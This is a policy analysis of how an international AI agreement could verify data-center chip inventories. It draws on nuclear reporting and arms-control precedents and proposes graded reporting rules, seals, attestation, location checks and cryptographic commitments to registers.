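The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets nuclear plant operators determine, in most cases, whether a change needs its approval. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a licensed plant can change its equipment or procedures without asking the NRC if the change leaves the technical specifications in its licence alone and meets none of eight criteria. These include whether the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers, and whether it could cause a new type of accident. If a change meets any of the criteria, the operator must apply for a licence amendment. For changes made without approval, the operator must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every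 24 months.

The rule's weakness is that an operator can classify a change wrongly. At the San Onofre plant in California, the utility replaced the steam generators around 2010 and concluded that most of the design changes needed no license amendment. A tube leaked in January 2012, engineers found unexpected wear in many others, and the utility closed the plant for good in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the commission's staff had missed opportunities to question the utility's evaluation. Critics had argued from the start of the dispute that the new generators were not a like-for-like replacement.

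A data center operator would have an easier test to apply, because anyone can see whether a replacement chip is the same model as the old one. Reactor operators have to judge whether a new steam generator makes an accident more likely, which nobody can do exactly. A verifier can also check the data center operator's answer later, because each entry in the register names the model. Self-screening therefore looks safer for chips than for reactors, provided the questions stay this factual.

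### Monthly reports on material

States report changes to their stock of nuclear material separately from design changes, and by fixed deadlines. The IAEA must receive an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred, and the results of a physical inventory within 30 days after the operator finishes counting. Special reports on possible losses of material are due immediately, and the agency's model allows 72 hours for losses or changes to containment that exceed limits set in the Facility Attachment.

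The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) specifies the reports in detail, including their punctuation. The state names the official responsible and numbers its reports consecutively within each material balance area, so a missing report leaves a gap. For each change, it gives the date, the batch of material, the number of items, a code for the type of change and, if material has moved, the shipper or receiver. It can add an explanation of up to 2,000 characters. A register of chips could copy most of this, as the table suggests.

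| Entry in a nuclear report | What the state records | Counterpart for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic receipt | Material from another balance area | Delivery from another declared site |
| Accidental gain | Material that staff unexpectedly find between physical inventories | A chip in a rack that the register does not list |
| Measured discard | Material disposed of so that nobody can use it again | Certified destruction |
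| Rebatching | Material moved between batches, with equal decreases and increases | Working chips moved between servers |
| Transfer to retained waste | Irrecoverable material kept on site but taken off the inventory | None, since a chip listed as broken may still work |

The entry for accidental gain is worth keeping because operators are more likely to report an unlisted server they find if they can do so without admitting a violation.

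A deadline of 30 days after the end of the month is slow for chips, though. An operator that replaced a chip on the first day of a month could leave the change unreported for about 60 days. At 25 replacements a day, the verifier's copy of the register could be missing about 1,500 replacements. Officials set the deadline in the 1970s, when nuclear operators had to compile these reports by hand, but a data center's maintenance software could produce one overnight.

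A state must tell the agency two weeks before it prepares more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material for export (an effective kilogram weights each material by its usefulness for weapons). Smaller shipments to the same country count together if the exporting state expects them to pass that amount within three months, which prevents states from avoiding the duty by splitting shipments. If two weeks' notice would delay a shipment, the state can give shorter notice by telephone and send the form later. The agency says immediately whether it intends to inspect, but the export does not need its approval.

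### The traffic under New START

New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange full data every six months and send individual notifications in between. Each missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifier. The parties generally had five days to report a change in the data, but had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. buzb.uz's *New START expires* counts more than 25,000 notifications and over 300 inspections in ten years. That is roughly 2,500 notifications a year, or seven a day, for both countries combined.

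None of this is still in effect. Russia stopped exchanging data and notifications when it suspended its participation in early 2023, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump did not take up a Russian proposal to respect the central limits for one more year. The expiry also ended the 18 inspections a year that the treaty allowed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

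After Russia stopped reporting, the last exchange was still of some use to American analysts because missiles stay in service for decades. A register of chips would go out of date much faster. If an operator refreshed between a sixth and a third of its chips each year and replaced a few percent more, up to two fifths of the register's entries would be out of date after a year without reports. A suspension clause modelled on those in arms control treaties would therefore do more damage in an agreement on chips, and negotiators might want the other parties to gain an immediate right to inspect any party that stopped reporting.

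### What AI companies already report

Existing law requires little reporting that a verifier could use. The US duty to report large clusters ended when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that imposed it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports from companies that had or planned a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, but it had not adopted the rule when the order was revoked. In January 2025 the department also issued a rule that would have tied many more exports of AI chips to conditions on the data centers receiving them, but in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. The department does require inventory logs from data centers with advance approval to receive controlled chips. These logs come closest to a register, but only a small group of sites has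 to keep them.

European reporting duties apply either to AI models or to data centers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or of learning that it will. Under EU energy law, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report figures such as power demand, floor area and energy use once a year. That threshold is equivalent to about 500 H100s, which is low enough to cover most sites of interest. But annual power figures would not reveal which chips an operator had installed, and because the law exists to improve energy efficiency, nobody checks the figures against the equipment in the racks.

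### Fourteen days' notice for every chip

The most specific proposal for chips is Article V of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Each state would have to submit a register of all its covered chip clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any planned transfer of AI chips, within the country or abroad, at least 14 days ahead. The agreement's technical body would have to approve each planned transfer in advance, and inspectors could watch. For emergency transfers, made for safety or security reasons, the state would notify the technical body as soon as practicable, and the body would check afterwards that the transfer had happened as reported.

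The draft's two-week period is similar to the one in the IAEA's rule for exports of nuclear material, but the draft is otherwise far stricter. It has no minimum quantity, also covers domestic transfers, and requires approval where the IAEA requires only notice.

At Titan's rate of about 9 percent a year, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 9,000 a year. If every replacement counted as a transfer, the operator would file about 25 notices a day, and about 350 replacements would be in the 14-day wait at any one time. A failed chip can keep a whole eight-chip server out of use, so the wait could idle up to 2,800 chips, or 2.8 percent of the site. At half a percent a year, the low end of the range for ordinary repair, about 19 replacements would be waiting and about 150 chips would be idle, which an operator could tolerate. Giving notice earlier would not avoid the wait, because software that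 predicts faults seldom gives more than a day or two of warning.

Approval would also let the United States and China hold up each other's spare parts. The technical body would answer to an Executive Council that initially consisted of those two countries, and either could veto the body's decisions. Article V sets no deadline for the body's answer, so an official in either country could also block parts by delaying it. This would be easiest during a dispute about something else.

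Counting broken chips as working until their destruction is certified adds to the burden. If the technical body certified destruction once a quarter, up to 2,250 dead chips at the same site could still count as working at any one time. The draft also bans salvage and resale of parts unless the technical body expressly authorizes it, so a manufacturer that repaired circuit boards with recovered components would need permission. Scher and colleagues have good reason to be strict, because false scrapping records are an easy way to hide chips. But certification would have to be frequent, perhaps monthly, and might have to take place at the data center.

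The register, by contrast, would be too loose. The draft would make an operator wait 14 days to install a spare chip, but the operator could then leave the swap out of the register for up to 90 days. An operator could replace about 2,200 chips between updates, and an inspector who arrived on the last day would find that many listed chips missing and as many unlisted ones in their places.

### Reading or amending the rule

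Scher and colleagues probably did not mean to regulate each repair. Their optional cap on yearly chip production allows for replacing aging chips, and Article VI of their draft presumes approval of transfers within and between the parties. The draft does not define "transfer", so a sympathetic reader could take it to mean a change of site or owner. Under that reading, an operator that received spares once a month and sent failed chips away once a quarter would give notice 16 times a year instead of 9,000.

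The emergency clause is a poor substitute because a failed chip in a training cluster does not threaten safety or security. An operator that declared 25 emergencies a day would also make the clause useless for real ones.

The draft's rules on training take a better approach. Before a large training run starts, the technical body would approve a set of small modifications to the procedure, which the developer could then make and report during the run. An amendment applying the same idea to hardware might read: "A Party may replace an AI chip with another of the same model from the facility's registered spares without prior notice, if the operator enters both serial numbers in the register within 24 hours."

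The condition about registered spares is necessary because an operator could otherwise keep a storeroom of uncounted chips and install them under the pretence of making repairs. If spares already count towards a site's capacity, installing one changes the status of two chips but not the total.

### A graded scheme

The scheme in this part combines these precedents. No treaty or published proposal contains it, and the numbers are starting points for a site of about 100,000 chips.

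As under the US reactor rule, the operator would screen each change by answering a few factual questions and keeping the answers:

- Is the new chip a different model from the old one, or did it come from outside the registered spares?
- Will chips worth more than 16 H100-equivalents leave the site?
- Will the work let chips run as one cluster when the existing cabling would not?
- Will it alter the transformers, the cooling plant or the floor plan in the baseline?
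- Will it take the site above its agreed limit?

If the answer is no throughout, the operator only makes an entry in the log. If it is unsure, it uses the stricter grade.

| Grade | Trigger | Deadline | Contents | If the operator is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Like-for-like replacement from registered spares; moves within the site | Within 24 hours | Both serial numbers, model, position, time, reason | Inspectors check a larger sample if more than 1 percent of a month's entries are late |
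| Periodic report | The end of each month | Within 10 days | Opening stock, receipts, removals and closing stock for each model; chips away for repair; corrections | After 30 days, a full count at the operator's expense |
| Advance notice | New chip model; hall refresh; new link between buildings; more than 16 H100-equivalents leaving the site | 14 days before work or shipment | Models and quantities in and out, capacity before and after, cabling plan, destination of removed chips | An immediate count of the affected halls; after a second lapse in a year, prior agreement for all such changes for 12 months |
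| Prior agreement | Capacity above the agreed limit; new hall, or more power or cooling; link that exceeds a limit on cluster size | On the decision, with full plans 180 days before work | Floor plans, electrical and cooling ratings, planned chips, timetable | New equipment stays off and under seal, and the case goes to the parties |

After giving advance notice, the operator can proceed on the stated date unless the verifier objects, and the verifier has seven days to say whether inspectors will come. Under prior agreement, the operator has to wait for the verifier's approval, but the verifier should have a deadline too, say 60 days, so that it cannot block construction by not replying.

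Operators would have to give notice of a new hardware model even if they install only one server of it. The first server of a new generation shows that the operator can now get more efficient hardware, so inspectors would have to recalculate the capacity ceiling. If the ceiling had risen above the agreed limit, they would have to rely on the chip count from then on.

#### Why chips that leave need notice first

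Reporting deadlines should depend on what somebody could do with the chips before the report arrived. The IAEA sets its detection goals in the same way. It aims to detect a diversion within about a month for material that a state could quickly turn into a weapon, and within a year for material that would need much more processing.

By Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 in training performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A group of n such chips would reach their forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP after

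t ≈ 11,600 / n days.

For 1,000 chips this is about 12 days, and for 10,000 it is little more than one day. If operators reported monthly, news of a 1,000-chip shipment would probably reach the verifier after a forbidden run had finished, so the operator has to announce the shipment before it leaves. Changes inside a monitored site can be reported later, because inspectors there would also be watching how the operator used the chips. Under an agreement that forbade only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, t would be a thousand times longer and the verifier could accept later reports.

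The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents for shipments needs the IAEA's rule on small parcels, or an operator could send out two eight-chip servers a week and never give notice. Shipments to the same owner or place within three months should count as one. So should shipments to several owners who are acting together, though coordination is harder to detect.

#### Changes that add up

An operator could also stay below the triggers for advance notice by spreading a refresh over many small jobs. For example, it could replace 100 H100s a day with chips twice as fast and call each batch a repair. The answer to the first question would reveal this, since the models differ. But some honest repairs will also bring in faster chips, because old models go out of production.

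A small yearly allowance would cover upgrades that result from repairs. The operator could log these without notice until they had added 0.5 percent to the capacity the parties last approved, which is 500 H100-equivalents for a site of 100,000. Replacing an eight-chip H100 server with one twice as fast uses up 8, so the operator could do this about 62 times a year. Replacing 100 chips a day in this way would use up the allowance on the fifth day. The allowance would have to be a percentage of a fixed capacity, not of last month's, for the same reason that inspectors compare each month's growth with the opening figure.

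The penalties in the table are mostly extra inspections, because a verifier can impose those without first proving intent. The IAEA did much the same at Fordow. A larger sample takes some of an honest but disorganized operator's time and exposes a dishonest one, so the verifier can apply the same penalty to both before knowing which it is dealing with. Extra inspections alone would not deter an operator willing to accept a few more of them in exchange for a month's delay, so late notice of a shipment or refresh should bring inspectors to the halls at once.

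Honest operators would have little reason to break these rules. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, the operator hid 1,000 H100s in a storeroom although it was below its limit of 110,000. If the storeroom had been on the floor plan and already had enough power and cooling, the operator would not have needed permission for them under this scheme. Skipping such an easy form is therefore more suspicious than trying to avoid a long approval process.

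### Forecasts

Operators plan refreshes and construction months ahead because they have to order chips and transformers. They could share those plans in a forecast, updated monthly, that lists the deliveries, refreshes, shutdowns and building work expected over the next 12 months, with more detail for the first three months.

If a state's reports include enough information about a nuclear plant's operating programme, the IAEA sends the state a general programme of inspections twice a year and adjusts it as plans change. A verifier of data centers could similarly schedule a full count for the quiet weeks between hardware refreshes, when the register has the fewest late entries, and have inspectors present when new servers arrive.

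Forecasts would reveal some of an operator's plans, so keeping them confidential would be important. An operator could also inflate its forecasts, for example by listing 20,000 new chips every quarter, so that any delivery would seem to have been forecast. The verifier should therefore use forecasts only to plan its work, and a forecast should never replace a notice. Each month's report should show which items on the previous list had happened. Delays would be normal, and the operator would only need to give a new date, as with nuclear shipments. If an operator's deliveries regularly exceeded its forecasts by thousands of chips, the verifier would have reason to visit.

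Operators can forecast repairs only as totals. A site that replaces 9,000 chips a year would expect to replace about 750 a month. If failures were independent, the monthly number would rarely fall outside 690 to 810, but Titan's records show bursts of failures when a part was defective. A month with 1,500 replacements would therefore be a reason to ask for the manufacturer's fault notice before becoming suspicious.

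### Emergencies

Some changes cannot wait 14 days. A coolant leak may force staff to clear a hall overnight, or a manufacturer may recall a type of board because it overheats. The draft agreement and the IAEA's rule on shipments both let the parties act first and complete the paperwork later. A graded scheme needs the same exception, with some limits.

In an emergency, the operator could move or replace whatever hardware it had to, but it would have to notify the verifier within 24 hours and, within a week, send the information an advance notice would have contained. Any chips it moved could go only to another declared site, and the verifier could inspect both sites. The operator would still have to stay within its agreed limit. If the only available replacements were faster chips, it could install fewer of them or leave some switched off until the parties reached an agreement.

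The verifier would also need to count emergencies. Two in a year at a large site would be unremarkable. If a site reported one every month, either its cooling was badly built or its staff were using the exception to get around the 14 days. In either case, the verifier could suspend the exception until an inspection found the cause.

### The workload

At the site with 9,000 replacements a year, technicians would make about 25 log entries a day. At five minutes each, the entries would take 750 hours a year, less than half of one person's working time. The operator would already be recording much of this information for maintenance and warranty claims.

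The verifier would receive far less. Each site would send about 20 documents a year: twelve monthly reports, notices of two or three hall refreshes, one or two notices of network changes and four of shipments of dead chips. Occasionally it would also apply for a new hall. If there were 500 such sites, they would send about 10,000 documents a year, four times the traffic under New START, but about 24 people could read them at four hours each. Under the literal reading of Article V, the same sites would send 4.5 million requests for approval a year, most of them for a single broken chip. Handling these would take about 440 people, even at ten minutes each.

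This system would need funding. The UK already charges fees for its nuclear regulator's work on design declarations, and the draft regulations would extend them to the new declarations for facilities that change purpose or capacity. Data center fees could vary by grade, from nothing for logged repairs to the full cost of processing applications to expand.

Many small sites would add heavily to the reporting load, because the number of monthly reports depends on how many sites there are and hardly at all on their size. Under the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a university with three servers would be a declared facility. If there were 20,000 such sites, they would file 240,000 monthly reports a year. A site with 1,000 chips replaces fewer than two a week even at Titan's rate, so it could report every 90 days, the interval Scher and colleagues chose for the register. Their draft would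 also let the technical body require a state to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities if it had too many facilities to monitor.

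## Checking the reports against independent records

The operator writes every entry in its register and can leave out any chip it wants to hide. The verifier therefore needs a separate record of the same hardware, which the operator does not write and cannot edit.

A second record is useful only if the operator can't falsify it along with the first. Suppose a violation has a 50 percent chance of showing up in a check of the register and the same chance of showing up in a record made at the gate. It escapes both 25 percent of the time if the two are independent, but 50 percent of the time if the operator's staff copy the gate record from the register. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to what chips compute. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to interviews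 with staff, so that a failure in one does not defeat the others. For counting chips, the possible independent sources are gates, cameras, seals, the chips' digital identities and suppliers' records.

### Gates

From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors monitored the gate of a missile plant at Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors monitored one at Magna, Utah. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on assembling a permitted one, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's from outside. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant. They could check every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, and the Americans also used an X-ray machine to image part of each missile inside its canister. The two sides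 quarrelled over how to operate the machine, and in 1990 a few missiles left the plant without being scanned.

The method is attractive for data centers because the inspectors did not need to see the workshops. At a data center, they would have to check hardware both entering and leaving. For each hardware model, the gate record matches the register if arrivals equal the receipts in the register, departures equal the removals, and the serial numbers agree.

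In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 chips, the operator hid 1,000 H100s in a storeroom in October. They would have come through the gate as 125 eight-chip servers with no matching entries in the register, and the verifier could have asked about them that week instead of in December. If the operator had kept 1,000 old chips from the hall it cleared in spring, the gate record would have shown 9,000 chips leaving, while the register listed 10,000.

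Turnover causes few problems for this method, because repairs inside the building involve the gate only when spares arrive or dead chips leave. Replacing old servers at a site of this size would send an average of 12 to 23 servers a day through the gate, counting both arrivals and departures. A few people could scan that many labels, though they would be much busier while a whole hall's servers were being replaced.

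The small size of the hardware is a bigger problem. A missile stage is several metres long, so inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore cars. A single chip module fits in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to check bags and vans. They would also need to know every exit, which they could learn from the floor plans and visits that make up the slow part of the baseline.

Staffing is the other difficulty. At 30 inspectors a gate, 500 sites would need up to 15,000 people, while the 20 largest would need 600. The United States and Russia continued monitoring Votkinsk under a later treaty until 2009, then replaced it in New START with the notifications described earlier. Permanent gate teams therefore seem realistic only for the largest data centers. No state has tried one at a data center, although the method was used elsewhere for 20 years.

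### Cameras

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at each data center and then install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips do not leave. The IAEA has used cameras this way for decades. It houses them in cases that reveal tampering, and inspectors review the pictures later.

A camera at a door records crates and trolleys, and one in an aisle records which rack a technician opened and when. Neither can identify a chip, because chips sit under heat sinks inside closed servers. So the footage is useful for checking events against the operator's log. Each time a technician takes a server out of a rack, the log should have an entry at about the same time.

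Footage of rack openings can be checked against the repair log only if operators also log repairs that do not involve AI chips. At the rates in Cao and colleagues' second-hand cluster, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 17 repairs a day, two of them involving a GPU. Reviewing all 17 would take about an hour and a half at five minutes each. Reviewing a random one in ten would take less than ten minutes, and if staff had opened 30 racks without logging it, the reviewer would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The reviewer has to draw the sample from the footage, because a sample drawn from the log would miss the unlogged openings.

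During a refresh, dozens of people may be moving racks through a hall at once, which makes it impractical to check each opening against the log. Cameras at the doors would still give a rough count of the racks going in and out.

In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access with verifiable door controls and chips that prove their identity. He points out that much of the technology exists but that nobody has written the standards an agreement would have to cite.

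### Seals

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door, crate or cabinet. Some IAEA seals are small metal capsules with unique marks inside, which inspectors photograph before use and check against the photographs afterwards. Others contain a loop of optical fiber and record the time of each opening. If a seal is intact, an inspector can reuse the last count of whatever is behind it, provided there is no other way in. A broken seal shows only that someone opened it, so inspectors have to count again.

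Seals therefore work best on things that people seldom open. Suppose a site has 3,125 racks of 32 chips, and staff replace parts at the same rate as Cao and colleagues, which means opening a rack about 6,250 times a year. Each rack would be opened twice a year on average, and only about 14 percent of the seals would survive the year (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). Inspectors would have to replace about 17 seals a day, and they could learn little about the site as a whole from the seals that survived.

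A seal works much better on a store of spares. A site of this size could keep 5,000 to 20,000 spare chips. If the operator took out a week's supply at a time, it would open the store 52 times a year and, even at Titan's high replacement rate, would need only 175 loose chips. Inspectors could then verify thousands of chips by checking one seal and one week's entries.

Inspectors could also seal a hall that stands empty or switched off between refreshes, crates of dead chips awaiting destruction, and the ends of cables that could join two buildings into one cluster. Seals are ready for all of these uses. The IAEA already relies on them, and a storeroom door at a data center is no harder to seal than one at a nuclear plant.

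### Chips that identify themselves

Many recent AI chips can prove their identity electronically through a procedure called attestation. The maker stores a secret number, the private key, in each chip during manufacture and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier later sends the chip a new random number. The chip uses its private key to sign that number and measurements of its firmware (its built-in software), then sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and uses the certificate to check that the key came from the maker.

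A valid answer shows that a chip with this key was switched on and reachable at that moment. Because the challenge is new each time, the operator cannot reuse an old answer. An inspector beside a server could also challenge its chips and compare the answers with the labels. This would expose dummy servers with copied stickers, like those in the Super Micro case, because a copied sticker cannot produce a signed answer.

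Nvidia offers attestation through Fleet Intelligence, a free service for owners and operators of its data center GPUs. A small program on each server gathers signed measurements from the GPUs and sends them to a cloud service, where Nvidia compares them with the expected values for that firmware, either daily or on demand. The service can monitor three generations of GPU but attests only the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which leaves out the H100. This seems to be a limit of the service and not of the chip, since Intel lists the H100 among the GPUs that its own attestation service supports. Intel's service also shows that a company other than the chip's maker can do the verification.

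The main advantage of checking a register with software is coverage. Inspectors who check 300 entries by hand may miss a few dozen false ones, but software could challenge every listed chip every night. The register matches if every chip listed as in use responds. When a technician replaces a chip, the old key stops responding and a new one appears, and the log should show both changes within a day.

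Chips under repair cannot respond to a verifier. If 25 replacements a day each take an eight-chip server out of use for two days, about 400 chips would be unresponsive at any time because of repairs alone. A forbidden training run on 400 H100s would take about a month, so a verifier could reasonably wait a week before asking to see any chip that still had not responded.

Attestation also has limits that changing the schedule cannot fix. Boxed spares and broken chips cannot respond to a challenge, and a chip that the operator has not listed never receives one. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, other equipment could respond in that chip's place.

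In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by measurable differences in the hardware instead of by a stored key. They report up to 100 percent accuracy in recognizing the same GPU again, but only in small tests. At a site with 100,000 chips, a method that was right 99.9 percent of the time would misidentify about 100 each time it checked them all.

Between rival states, the hardest part would be trusting the chip maker. An American verifier would have to rely on certificates from a Chinese chip company, and a Chinese verifier on certificates from Nvidia. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification, and expect states to be able to get around it until researchers make substantial progress.

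### Locating a chip from a distance

Attestation does not reveal where a chip is. The usual way to find out is to time the answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server after t milliseconds is at most

d = 200 · t / 2 = 100 · t

kilometres away. An answer after 3 milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres. Several servers in different cities narrow the area down. An operator can delay an answer but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a chip can seem further away than it is, but not nearer, as long as its key is safe.

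Most of the evidence on this method comes from US efforts to stop smugglers taking AI chips to China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who compared five kinds of location check on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers concluded that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. Inspections by mail or video, and inventory software, fell short on security. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. Feldgoise still describes the limitations of timed signals as serious and recommends inspections as a supplement.

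These results apply only partly to an agreement on capacity, because a verifier needs to know whether a chip is in the hall where the operator listed it, while an export official needs to know only whether it has reached another country. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, a verifier could not distinguish a declared data center from a secret one in the next suburb. Location checks could still show, without a site visit, that a chip had left the region.

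The method has gone from proposal to product in about two years. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* relays a Reuters report that the company had built a feature to estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service. It has not given a start date. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one very large site holds, and that Nvidia will keep checking products at customers' sites after shipment.

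The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would require security mechanisms on advanced chips before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists export certificates, regular check-ins with a server and software authentication as possible mechanisms. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, a House committee passed the bill in March 2026, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The version she describes would accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring. If officials took inventory monitoring to include ordinary inventory software, they would be accepting a method that CSET considers not secure enough.

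An industry group that includes Nvidia called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026), Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, at least for tracking rough location.

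Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that operators could route location signals through other networks or disable them, and that knowing where a chip is has little value without knowing who uses it. Rerouting adds delay, so it cannot by itself make a distant chip seem close. Disabling the signals would be a problem for export officials, who may have no right to visit the owner, but under an agreement with inspections it would give inspectors a reason to visit. Hoefer's point about users is stronger, because a location check cannot show who is using a chip.

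### Suppliers' records

Chip sellers keep their own records, so a verifier could ask them for the serial numbers they had shipped to a site and compare these with the register. A shipped chip that is missing from the register may be hidden or still in transit. If the register includes a chip that is on no seller's list, the chip may be second-hand, or it may have come from a site that has not reported that it left.

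Shipping, like late entries, creates mismatches even when no one is cheating. If 10,000 chips arrive over 30 days and each takes five days to ship, about 1,700 are in transit at any time. The verifier should therefore compare delivery dates, not shipping dates. Repairs also create records, because a manufacturer that replaces a chip under warranty normally wants the serial number of the failed one. Its warranty records could confirm thousands of small changes that no inspector would see.

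These records already exist, but the verifier would have to obtain them from many companies. According to Tavenner's interview, a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can exploit each transaction. She cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, so sellers' records can fail to show where large numbers of chips are. A seller in the inspected state might also be under pressure to alter its records. A verifier that recorded chips as they left the factory would depend less on intermediaries.

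US authorities have sometimes tracked chip shipments directly instead of relying on paperwork. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that they had secretly put tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. An agreement could do this openly by requiring the seller to attach a tracker and a seal to each large shipment, and inspectors would remove both on arrival.

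### Which record catches which violation

The table shows how the five records apply to different ways of breaking the rules, assuming that the verifier compares each record with the register and that the equipment works.

| Violation | Gate | Cameras | Seals | Attestation | Suppliers' records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips arrive and the operator does not list them | Yes | Crates, but not their contents | Only if the chips go into a sealed room | No | Yes, if a known seller supplied them |
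| Old chips stay on site, but the register lists them as gone | Yes, too few leave | Perhaps | Yes, if inspectors sealed them when they came out of use | No | No |
| Chips leave but stay on the list | Yes | Crates, but not their contents | Only if they were in a sealed store | Yes, if they had been in use | No |
| Chips that the register lists as destroyed go to a secret site | Departure, but not destination | No | Yes, if the crates stay sealed until destruction | No | Only if the recycler is honest |
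| Faster chips replace listed ones without an entry | Yes | No | No | Yes, the old chips stop answering | Yes, if a known seller supplied them |

Gate monitoring catches the most but is the most expensive. Attestation and suppliers' records are much cheaper because computers can compare the lists, and together they cover new, missing and substituted chips. Neither deals well with old chips that leave the register. The cheapest remedy seems to be to seal hardware as soon as the operator takes it out of use. For a hall of 10,000 chips in racks of 32, that would take 313 seals, which inspectors could attach during their visit for the refresh.

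Staff are another source of information that the operator does not fully control. Hiding 1,000 running chips requires technicians, electricians and someone to order the equipment. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and ready to use, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### Keeping the register private

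An operator has good reasons not to hand over a complete register. The mix of chip models reveals how much computing power a company has, and the refresh plan reveals when it will have more. The layout of a cloud provider's halls may show which customers rent which machines, and some sites serve an army or an intelligence agency. Hoefer warns that a system for tracking chips would become a target and could reveal the locations of sensitive sites.

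Monitoring products can collect far more than a count requires. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence gathers data on power, temperature and how busy each GPU is, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia publishes the program's source code, so operators can inspect what it collects, and the program cannot change the server's settings. A verifier should receive only the chip's identity, its model and whether the check succeeded.

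#### Reading the register on site

The simplest way to protect the register's contents is to keep the register at the data center. Inspectors read it there on the operator's computer, compare it with the hardware in the racks, and take away only their conclusions, much as the IAEA does with sensitive drawings.

This protects almost everything except what the inspectors remember, but the verifier cannot compare sites. If two operators list the same serial number, the verifier will miss it because each register looks correct on its own. Analysts at headquarters also cannot add up small mismatches over several years unless inspectors are allowed to take the totals home. An agreement should allow that, because a list of mismatches reveals little about the operator's business.

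#### Reporting totals

An operator could instead report only its total capacity, or a state could report only the total for all its sites. Totals hide the layout, the customers and the mix of models. They also hide violations, because missing chips and unlisted ones can cancel out.

If a site rounds its reported capacity to the nearest 5,000 H100-equivalents, its true capacity may be as much as 2,500 higher. That is more than six times what a violator would need to finish a forbidden training run in a month under Scher and colleagues' limits. Totals are suitable for publication, or for exchange between governments that want a general picture, but inspectors would need the details behind them.

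#### Committing to entries without showing them

As a compromise, the operator can use cryptography to commit to the contents of its register today and reveal selected entries later. This relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a hash. Anyone with the text can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from the hash or find a second text with the same hash.

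For each entry eᵢ, the operator picks a long random string rᵢ and calculates

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, rᵢ).

It then hashes the results in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, which it sends to the verifier. For a register of 100,000 entries this takes 17 rounds. The structure is called a Merkle tree. Serial numbers follow patterns, so without the random strings an outsider could hash every plausible entry and look for matches.

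When inspectors arrive, they choose 300 entries at random. For each one, the operator reveals the entry, its random string and the 17 other hashes needed to recalculate the final hash. If the result matches what the operator sent earlier, the entry was in the register at that time. This meets the condition that the operator fix its register before the inspectors draw their sample, although the inspectors have not seen the register. Even with monthly inspections, they would see at most 3.6 percent of the entries in a year.

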